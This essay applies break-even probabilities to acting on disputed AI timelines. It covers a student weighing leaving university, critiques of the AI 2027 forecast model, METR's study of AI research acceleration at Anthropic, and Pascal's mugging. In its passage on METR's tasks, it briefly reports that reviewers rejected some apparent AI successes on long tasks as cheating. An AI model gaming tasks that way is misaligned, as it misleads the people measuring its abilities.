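# Acting on an unlikely but high-stakes scenario: when to bet on a disputed AI timeline

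## The decision: probability, stakes and the cost of being wrong

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. It is strictly a probability distribution over years, though people often reduce it to a single date. The milestone that usually matters for planning is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. People with short timelines think it is a few years away, and people with long timelines think it is a decade or more away. Many informed critics dispute the arguments for short timelines, but if those arguments are right, many ordinary plans are wrong. People and governments therefore have to decide how much to stake on a conclusion they may not believe.

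A student halfway through a four-year degree in December 2026 might come across an argument that AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work by the end of 2029. If the argument is right and she stays, she will study for jobs that won't exist during two of the last three years in which her labour is worth much. If it is wrong and she leaves, she will be looking for work in a fairly normal economy without a degree. She could take a leave of absence, which would let her return, or withdraw permanently.

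### The best argument, the belief and the action

Suppose she reads every forecast she can find and decides that the argument for 2029 is the best, because it uses more data than the others and has smaller errors. It can still be more likely to be wrong than right. She might give it a 40% chance of being sound, the next best argument 15%, and the one after that 10%.

Her overall probability that AI will automate office work by 2029 is separate from her confidence in this argument for it. It has to cover both the case where the argument holds and the case where it fails, since AI might automate office work by then even if the argument is bad.

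What she should do depends on what she stands to gain and lose as well as on what she believes. People insure houses that they fully expect not to burn down, and they ignore things they are sure of when they can do nothing useful about them. So "nobody has a better model, so we should plan for 2029" is a bad inference, and so is "the model is badly flawed, so we can ignore it", because neither weighs how likely the scenario is against the gains and losses from acting on it.

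### The break-even probability

The arithmetic is short. Let p be her overall probability that the scenario is true, meaning that AI can do nearly all white-collar work by the end of 2029. Let B be what she gains by leaving if it is true, and C what she loses by leaving if it is false, each time compared with staying. On average, leaving is then worth

p × B − (1 − p) × C

and that is above zero when p × B is bigger than (1 − p) × C. Collect the terms in p on one side and the condition becomes

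p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the scenario is more likely than that, the action is worth taking. Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic medical version as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating someone who turns out not to be ill. Dividing the top and bottom of C/(B + C) by C gives the same formula, with C in place of H.

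As a made-up example, suppose leaving is worth 9 to her if the scenario is true, whichever way she leaves. The units don't matter, since only the ratio of B to C affects the result. If the scenario is false, she loses 1 by taking a leave of absence, because she graduates a bit late, and the break-even probability is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. If she withdraws for good, she loses 5 instead, which raises the break-even probability to 5/(9 + 5), or about 36%.

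B is easy to get wrong because it measures the difference her action makes, which can be small even when the scenario is enormous. In the online discussion *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, one reply grants that skipping university is a reasonable response to expecting civilisation to collapse in two or three years, but adds that it won't gain the student much either. It suggests deciding based on the plausible worlds where the choice matters more. This is a point about leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario is the real one. If a couple of extra years of junior office work would gain her only 0.5, the break-even probability for withdrawing is 5/5.5, or 91%.

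B could even be negative. A contributor to another thread, *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, suspects that a degree may become a stronger signal to employers as AI improves. If so, leaving would be the wrong choice in some worlds with very capable AI. At the other extreme, a large enough B pushes the break-even probability towards zero, so a one-in-a-billion scenario could seem to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

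The scenario also needs a definition that keeps p and B separate. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent, and then count the chance of that outcome twice. The student would make the same mistake if she defined her scenario as "AI makes my degree worthless" and then shrank B to allow for the chance that the degree keeps its value. She would be safer defining the scenario by what AI can do and by when, and estimating separately what she would gain by leaving. Her choice doesn't affect when AI arrives, but a government's might, and then p can't be treated as a single fixed number.

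Finally, she may weigh losses more heavily than gains. If she has no savings and counts every loss double, C becomes 2 for the leave and 10 for withdrawing, and the break-even probabilities rise to 18% and 53%.

### Doubt about the argument

She still has to estimate p. Suppose the argument for 2029 ends in a probability of 50%. She can't simply use that figure as p. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why for scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Such a report gives the probability of the catastrophe assuming that its own reasoning is sound, so a reader also has to account for the chance that it isn't.

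Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Doubt therefore raises very low estimates, and Ord and colleagues note that it lowers very high ones in the same way.

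In the student's case the formula is

p = q × m + (1 − q) × b

where q is the chance that the argument is sound, m is the probability the argument gives, and b is what she would believe without it. She has q at 0.4 and m at 0.5. Say b is 0.05. Then p is 0.4 × 0.5 plus 0.6 × 0.05, which is 0.20 plus 0.03, or 23%. That is above the 10% she needs for a leave of absence and below the 36% she needs for withdrawing, so on these numbers she should take the leave and should not withdraw. (If she counts losses double, the leave still passes, though not by much.)

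The formula can also be solved for q. With m and b unchanged, p reaches 10% when q is only 11%, so she would have good reason to take a leave of absence even if she thought the argument was just 11% likely to be sound. To justify withdrawing, she would have to think it at least 68% likely to be sound.

Ord and colleagues suggest breaking a figure like 0.4 into the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, and the chance that the calculations are correct. For an AI timeline, the theory might be that scores on standard tests track the ability to do real jobs, and the model would be the curve that the forecaster fits to those scores. If she gives these 0.6 and 0.7, and gives the calculations 0.95, the product is almost exactly 0.4. The 0.95 may be too high. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets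 in real-world use, though many of those errors presumably changed nothing important.

The right value of b depends on how the argument fails. If it fails because of an arithmetical slip, 2029 may be nearly as likely as before. The writer Ramez Naam gives a different reason in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolations from tests imply. If the argument fails for that reason, the scenario itself becomes less likely, and b should be low. The value of b gets less attention than it deserves, because people tend to talk as if refuting an argument refuted its conclusion, which amounts to setting b at zero. Moving b from 0.05 to 0.20 would lift p from 23% to 32%, close to the point where withdrawing becomes worthwhile.

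### When forecasters cannot agree

This report has so far used 23% as an example of a fairly low probability, but informed people disagree about whether the probability is low. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected a roughly similar milestone in 2050, assuming it comes this century.

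Forecasters' track records don't settle the dispute over timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts had. This is a reason to discount their later dates somewhat, but forecasters can underestimate the next test score and still be right about the labour market in 2029. Some of the relevant evidence is also not public. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading AI company, redacted the most important data from the outside study that most alarmed forecasters in November 2026.

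When informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the right model, the situation is called deep uncertainty. Break-even probabilities are still useful, because the student can compare them with a range instead of a single number. Suppose she can't rule out anything between 5% and 60%. The 10% for a leave of absence is near the bottom of that range, so she can take the leave without deciding which forecasters are right. The 36% for withdrawing is near the middle, so withdrawing would be a bet on the question the forecasters can't resolve, and she would do better to look for a different action.

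### Staying put and keeping the choice open

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess risks in public debate, argues that doing nothing until the disagreement ends is simply one option among others. Risk managers regularly have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement, because they have nothing better. For the student, doing nothing means staying enrolled. If the scenario is true, the student then loses 9. At a probability of 23%, that is an average loss of about 2.1, compared with 0.8 for the leave and 3.9 for withdrawing.

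Another way to measure these losses is regret, the difference between what an action yields in a scenario and what the best action for that scenario would have yielded. If she can only stay or withdraw, her largest possible regret is 9 for staying and 5 for withdrawing. Someone who wanted only to minimise the largest possible regret would withdraw, even though the averages at 23% favour staying. This rule is useful when no probabilities are available, but it gives an unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one.

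The leave and the withdrawal differ mostly in reversibility, meaning how easily she can undo the action later, and this depends partly on the rules. The Tech's *How to leave MIT* (2016) described a leave of up to two years, one per student, with a guaranteed return and minimal paperwork. The MIT Registrar's Office tells students on leave that they must apply to return, and it will not consider undergraduates who are by then candidates at another institution. A student who is counting on being able to return would do well to check the current terms.

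According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Some College, No Credential Student Outcomes* (2026), only 2.7% of working-age Americans who had left college without a credential re-enrolled in 2024–25. Among those with at least two years' worth of recent study, like the student here, the figure was 7.5%. These rates cover a single year and include people who left long ago and don't want to return, so they don't give her own odds. Still, they are a reason not to assume that she could easily reverse a withdrawal.

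A reversible action has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Waiting can have it too. Suppose she stays enrolled for one more year, and the evidence by then will have settled whether the scenario is true. She withdraws only if it is, and gains 5 instead of 9 because a year has gone. Waiting is therefore worth p × 5, and withdrawing today is better only if p is above 56%. That is well over the 36% she needed when the alternative was never to withdraw, so an action can exceed its break-even probability and still be premature. The threshold for the leave of absence rises from 10% to 20%, which is still below her 23%, so taking the leave now still beats waiting.

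Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probability thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. Between them, testing first is better than either treating or leaving the patient alone. A medical test gives its result in time to treat, but a year of watching AI might settle nothing. Decisive evidence might come only when the jobs are already going, in which case the student loses part of B by waiting and gains very little.

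If she mainly expects a normal career, she can also hedge, which means acting to limit her losses in case she is wrong. She could stay enrolled and do paid work in the summers, so that she has some savings and experience if AI does take over office work by 2029. This may also be a robust action, one that does acceptably well across the whole range of possible outcomes, though it may not be the best choice for any of them. She would earn less than if she had left and learn less than if she had only studied, but she would avoid ruin whether or not AI takes over office work by then. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies much the same standard to plans for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He writes that a plan is not good if it needs superintelligence to arrive after 2027, or if it counts on 2027 and has no fallback.

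She can also attach a trigger to the plan, an observation named in advance that starts, changes or stops an action. She might decide now that if employers in her field halve their graduate hiring by next autumn, she will apply for the leave. This helps only if she sees the hiring figures fall while there is still some paid work she could take leave to do.

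## The AI 2027 forecast: should a flawed model guide decisions if it is the best there is?

In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the whole economy within another year or two. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. The story came with five research appendices and the code for a simulation, which made it look much more rigorous than most writing about the future of AI. When a critic faulted the simulation in detail, one of its builders replied that it was still the least bad model available. Both could be right, and if they are, it isn't obvious how much the model should influence anyone's decisions.

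None of *AI 2027*'s authors had 2027 as their median forecast. Scott Alexander, who wrote up the story, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. Kokotajlo was forecasting the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI starts to improve AI very fast. The other authors had later medians, some in the early 2030s. They left the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Alexander suggested reading it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

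### How the model worked

The simulation estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) describes such a coder as an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, explains the model more clearly than its developers did.

The data came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of software and research tasks to estimate how long a task an AI can handle. If an AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was about a fifth as long.

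The AI 2027 modellers started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. They then asked how long the horizon would have to be for a superhuman coder, and disagreed widely: Eli Lifland said ten years and Nikola Jurkovic said a month and a half. To get from 15 minutes to those lengths they gave about 40% of their probability to each of two curves. On the exponential curve the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. On the "superexponential" one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1 and the next about 3.6. After n doublings the time elapsed, in months, is

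4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

However large n gets, this never exceeds 45, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

Halfway there, at 22.5 months, the horizon is about 24 hours on the superexponential curve and 8 hours on the exponential. At 40.5 months, it is nearly 500 working years on the superexponential and 128 hours, or about three working weeks, on the exponential.

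The model then sped up both curves, because AI already helps people build AI. At the start, each simulated day counted as about 1.1 days of progress, and this multiplier rose as the simulated AI got better. The model added a few months at the end for the superhuman coder to become cheap. The computer drew each uncertain quantity at random from a range, ran the calculation, and repeated this many times to get a spread of dates.

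The forecasters preferred another version, "benchmarks and gaps". They estimated when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, then followed the horizon curves from that date until they reached a lower threshold of about half a month. To this they added a series of gaps, each a direct guess at how many months AI would need to handle one difference between tidy test tasks and the real job, such as far larger bodies of code. At the central estimates, titotal counted about 18 months for the horizon step and about 24.5 for the other steps.

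### What titotal found wrong with it

The date at which the superexponential curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later doubling time shrinks, not on how good AI is today or how good it has to get. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

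The same property greatly reduces the disagreement between the two forecasters. Their thresholds differ by a factor of about 80, taking a working year as 2,000 hours. Before any speed-up, the exponential reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73, a gap of 28 months. The superexponential reaches them after 29 and 37 months, a gap of 8. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the 10%, which the April model treated as exactly known.

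The arguments for choosing this curve were thin. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but that change makes past progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to delete the argument. A better one is that long tasks may require few skills beyond those needed for slightly shorter ones. Lifland thinks going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. That sounds plausible, but it supports faster growth at very long horizons, and AI's horizon was 15 minutes.

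titotal also ran the model backwards, which is a fair test, since nothing special happened to AI research on the day the simulation starts. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. With the speed-ups included, the central superexponential curve did not match METR's historical data at all. The "exponential" curve, which the speed-ups had also bent upwards, matched it loosely. And although the write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, the code never used the fit: the forecasters simply typed in the dates they believed. Lifland defended this as legitimate judgement on top of a fit, and it can be, but readers needed to know how much of the result was judgement.

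To show how little the data constrained the answer, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit it, if one accepts a reason for ignoring a few points.

| Curve | Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Each takes 10% less, plus speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
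| New normal | The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| "Quadexp" | Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these and doesn't think them equally likely. Later measurements have thinned them out a bit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in February and March 2026 the best public models had an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, and companies' internal models probably 3 to 4 hours. Getting from 4 hours to Jurkovic's threshold by the middle of the year would have taken six more doublings in about four months, so the two fastest curves have failed.

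The measurement can't distinguish between the remaining trends. METR's uncertainty range for the 1.5-hour estimate was 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. Starting from 15 minutes a year earlier, the old seven-month doubling time gives 49 minutes, and the 3.5-month doubling time that METR saw in 2024–25 gives 2 hours 42 minutes. Both are close to the ends of that range, so one year of data was compatible with both the slow trend and a trend twice as fast. A few months before, the evidence had seemed to favour the slow trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for that model. METR also changed its set of tasks between that measurement and the later one.

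The tasks themselves also have problems, which affect every curve in the table. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that solutions to about a third of the tasks in the largest set can be found in AI training data, so a model may pass them from memory. On tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as cheating.

### Should anyone act on it?

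titotal's conclusion was practical. People should look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and avoid actions that would go badly wrong if their forecast did. What titotal minded most was people making life decisions on the strength of a toy model.

Lifland replied under titotal's post, speaking for Kokotajlo as well. They acknowledged several errors and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they still considered the model the best available and invited others to build a better one. By then Lifland had revised the model. The median date for a superhuman coder was now later, at 2029 or 2030 depending on the version, but the chance of one by the end of 2027 was still about 25 to 40%. He said that even someone who was sure horizons would not grow superexponentially on their own, but who accepted the rest of the model, should put that chance above 10%.

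Like the student's argument for 2029, the least bad model can justify a higher estimate even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a reader in June 2025 thought Lifland's revised model only 20% likely to be sound, and would otherwise have given a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a 5% chance. If the probability is 25 to 40% when the model is sound, the formula for doubtful arguments gives an overall probability of 9 to 12%. So even if nearly all of titotal's criticisms are right, they don't make the scenario negligible, though they do make it hard to defend a plan that needs the probability to be 40%.

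Ben West, another commenter, asked what people should use instead. If no model of AI timelines has strong theory or good validation behind it, he argued, telling people to wait for one leaves them with nothing. He later added that "I'm going off my intuition" is also a model and isn't automatically better. A commenter called JWS replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none, citing Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that people cited to support austerity until a spreadsheet error was discovered.

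These examples show what happens when people trust a number because it came out of a calculation, not that a rough model has to mislead. That was a danger with AI 2027. The AI 2027 team circulated a graph of the forecast which, as Lifland confirmed, their model had not produced, and pointed to new data that seemed to fit it. People who know that a model is mostly judgement can use it much as they would use an expert's opinion, but if they think it is mostly data, they will give it far too much weight. Publishing the model was still worthwhile, since titotal could find the mistakes only because the code was public.

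Doing nothing is also a bet, as it was for the student who stayed enrolled. Most people have done nothing about AI, so the typical error may be underreaction. This means the status quo shouldn't be favoured by default, but one still has to show that a particular action would help.

A stronger objection to titotal is that robust plans may not exist, or may be mediocre in every scenario. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years and wants to influence policy might go straight into state politics or try to work with the current administration. Someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to spend a decade building expertise, and it's hard to do both. If no middle course works, even rough estimates of how likely each scenario is, and of what each plan would achieve in it, matter a great deal. This seems right for one person's career, though less so for a large organisation,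 which can assign different people to different plans. It doesn't justify relying on AI 2027 in particular, because the less the data constrain a forecast, the less it can help with a choice that depends on exact odds.

Gregory Lewis, also in the comments, proposed using many models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving AI 2027 very little weight. This is better than choosing a single model, but people can still disagree about the weights. With equal weights on titotal's six curves, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is 50% at Jurkovic's threshold and 33% at Lifland's. Without the two curves that have since failed, the chances are 25% and zero. All six curves also rely on METR's time horizon. If that is a bad measure of the ability to do research, averaging the curves won't help.

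Anthony DiGiovanni argued that instead of choosing weights, people should keep a whole set of probabilities and call one action better than another only if it comes out ahead under every one of them. If the ranking depends on which probability is used, either choice is permissible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that an honest range for most questions would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the rule would never recommend anything. He prefers a best estimate that already allows for the model being wrong. DiGiovanni's rule reflects the uncertainty about AI timelines more honestly, but it gives no recommendation in the cases where people want help, so most will end up doing something like what Greenblatt suggests.

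By the end, the two sides were closer than the tone of the critique implied. Lifland agreed that people mostly shouldn't do things that would backfire badly if timelines are long. He still objected that titotal never gave a probability for, say, human-level AI by 2030, and that people can't look for robust plans without some idea of which futures are likely. His objection is fair, because a plan that is "robust to extreme uncertainty" can't be robust to everything, and somebody has to decide which possibilities to leave out.

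### How the forecast moved

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published on December 31, 2025, presents a rebuilt version of the model and a new milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was late 2029.

By April 2026 the forecast was mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons. Newly tested models had kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement based on one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had impressed him. That judgement may have been sensible, but it alone brings the date forward by about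 six months if the horizon simply doubles every four months.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their forecasts only slightly earlier and conceded much of what titotal had said. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how far growth would be superexponential. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had made a similar point in a January note (METR, 2026), writing that the forecast was highly sensitive to the shape of the curve and that there was little data on the shape. Lifland and his colleagues now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and they also tried using the companies' revenue.

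At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is harder than the automated coder, and is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a study that changed their minds. Mowshowitz quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

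METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Its main measurement was a combined index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

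The estimated doubling depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. One explanation for the gap is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR sensibly treated this as very weak evidence, since a person can write code much faster while the company waits just as long for its experiments to finish.

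The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a decent reason, and METR was free to say what it concluded. But METR depends on the company's goodwill for access, as critics quoted by Mother Jones complained. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement while seeing little of the underlying evidence.

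The most consequential finding may be a negative one. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks, it wasn't confident in the final one, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. (The study also bears on a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy.)

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast. They took METR's results to mean that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

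| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median: 2028 |
| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's revised model: medians of 2029 and 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
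| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

The 1.7 figure is roughly what results if progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is 1.72. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the bottom of the range METR found unsurprising, the same calculation would give 1.24. That is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for the year. How surprising the speed-up is therefore depends heavily on where the true acceleration falls in METR's range.

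The authors' response to the surprise is also open to question. One of their methods kept the old model but discarded every simulated history that didn't contain a 1.7-fold speed-up. The remaining histories gave a median of February 2027. But when a model gives under 4% probability to something that then happens, the model may be wrong, in which case the few runs that contained the speed-up are a poor guide to what comes next. The authors looked for such an error and reached no strong conclusion.

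They also used other methods. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's own figures on automated research tasks gave late 2027, and extrapolating what staff said about their productivity gave mid-2028. Lewis had asked for this sort of collection of models, and the results are fairly close together. However, several of them depend on a single company's measurements or its employees' beliefs. In the spring, Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from its Mythos model at about fourfold, while Greenblatt thought 1.6 was more accurate. The models also include no scenario in which progress stalls.

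### The case for later dates

The OpenAI and Google data that Naam used also show AI's time horizon on real work falling further behind the extrapolations. Inside OpenAI, the horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend predicted. Naam attributes the gap to test designers leaving out the messy tasks that make up most of a job, because they need tasks a computer can mark.

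Naam and METR could both be right. METR found fast progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, and Naam found slow progress on messy work at two other companies. Which finding better predicts progress in AI research depends on how much of that research consists of well-specified tasks or can be turned into them. If most of it can, AI could speed up its own development while remaining clumsy at ordinary office work. If most of the job is choosing the right experiment and noticing when a result is wrong, test scores will overstate how close AI is to becoming a superhuman researcher. Four months of data from OpenAI can't settle this, but it bears more directly on the dispute than test scores do. Naam used hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't released figures of similar quality.

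Other forecasts give later dates. METR's research notes (*Notas de investigación*) include a simpler version of the AI Futures model, with eight parameters, that Kwa built in February 2026. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 was published five months before METR's study. The different milestones explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Zvi, who takes short timelines very seriously, also disagrees with the November forecast. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

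Todd's scoring of recent forecasts showed that forecasters with long timelines don't have the better record. But that isn't a reason to keep moving their dates earlier, since they have now seen the same progress as everyone else and many have already updated their forecasts.

AI 2027's record is mixed. In an earlier grading, its authors estimated that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, pointed out that this number mostly reflected test scores and data-centre construction. The boost that AI was giving to research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of what they had predicted. By November, the authors estimated that this boost was five months ahead of schedule. AI research may have changed that much in the meantime, or nobody may yet be able to measure the boost well.

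Older models have failed because a single input was wrong. A discussion under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes the 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, which estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need. The model was close on spending and the price of computation. But it assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%, largely because the estimate relied on one paper about one image-recognition program. The November forecast relies on METR's study in much the same way.

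### What the forecast can support

Given the model's history of revisions, a simple test for acting on it is whether the action would have been worthwhile under every version. In June 2025 Lifland's estimate for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was 25 to 40%, and above 10% for someone who rejected the curve he favoured. A reader who distrusted the whole model could still have arrived at about 10%. An action with a break-even probability of 3 or 4% would have been worthwhile at any of these estimates, so the case for it didn't depend on METR's study or the November update. Many preparations have a break-even probability that low. A ministry could work out now what it would do if AI began to replace its staff, and a research group could prepare a plan for a year in which progress triples.

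An action that needs a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 passes only on the November forecast, which depends largely on a measurement with a range of 1.3 to 3 and on evidence that Anthropic has withheld. The central dates moved later by a year or more during 2025, then earlier again during 2026. As the forecast moved, an irreversible bet on 2027 made in April 2025 would have looked bad by December and good eleven months later. Such rapid shifts matter less if the action can be undone, because new evidence arrives every few months. If it can't be undone, they are a reason to wait, unless waiting would use up most of the time in which the action could help.

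The forecast doesn't support ignoring 2027 either. To do that, someone would need to be confident that METR's study is badly wrong, or that faster progress on well-specified tasks won't carry over to research. Naam's data makes the second claim plausible, but far from certain.

Lifland and colleagues go much further and call for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, or at least a substantial slowing, followed by an international agreement. Their forecast supports only part of that case, by giving a probability that the danger is close. Whether a pause is justified also depends on how much safer it would make the world and on what people would lose by it if AI was going to take until 2040 anyway, and we could not settle either question with a better timeline model.

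## Pascal's mugging: when huge stakes should not move us

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem of huge gains outweighing tiny probabilities. The name refers to the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. Pascal's infinite reward might explain the odd result, but Yudkowsky's version reaches it with stakes that are large but finite.

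### The wallet

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) presents the problem as a short dialogue. A man demands Pascal's wallet in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over. Pascal puts the chance that the man would keep his word at one in 1,000 and declines. The man raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal declines again because he doubts the man has that much money. This is sensible, because a bigger promise doesn't help if promises become less believable at least as fast as they become more generous.

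The mugger gets round this by claiming magical powers, with which he can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal finds this absurd but not impossible. He gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16, that the man has such powers and will use them as promised. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days, which is 10^18, and the expected gain in days is

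10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

Pascal can't find a mistake in this and gives up the wallet. His break-even probability was about 10^−18, and his estimate was a hundred times higher.

The order of events matters because the mugger picks the reward after Pascal names his probability. If Pascal had said 10^−30, the mugger could have offered 10^32 days. Only a probability of exactly zero would have protected Pascal, but no evidence can change the mind of someone who starts at zero.

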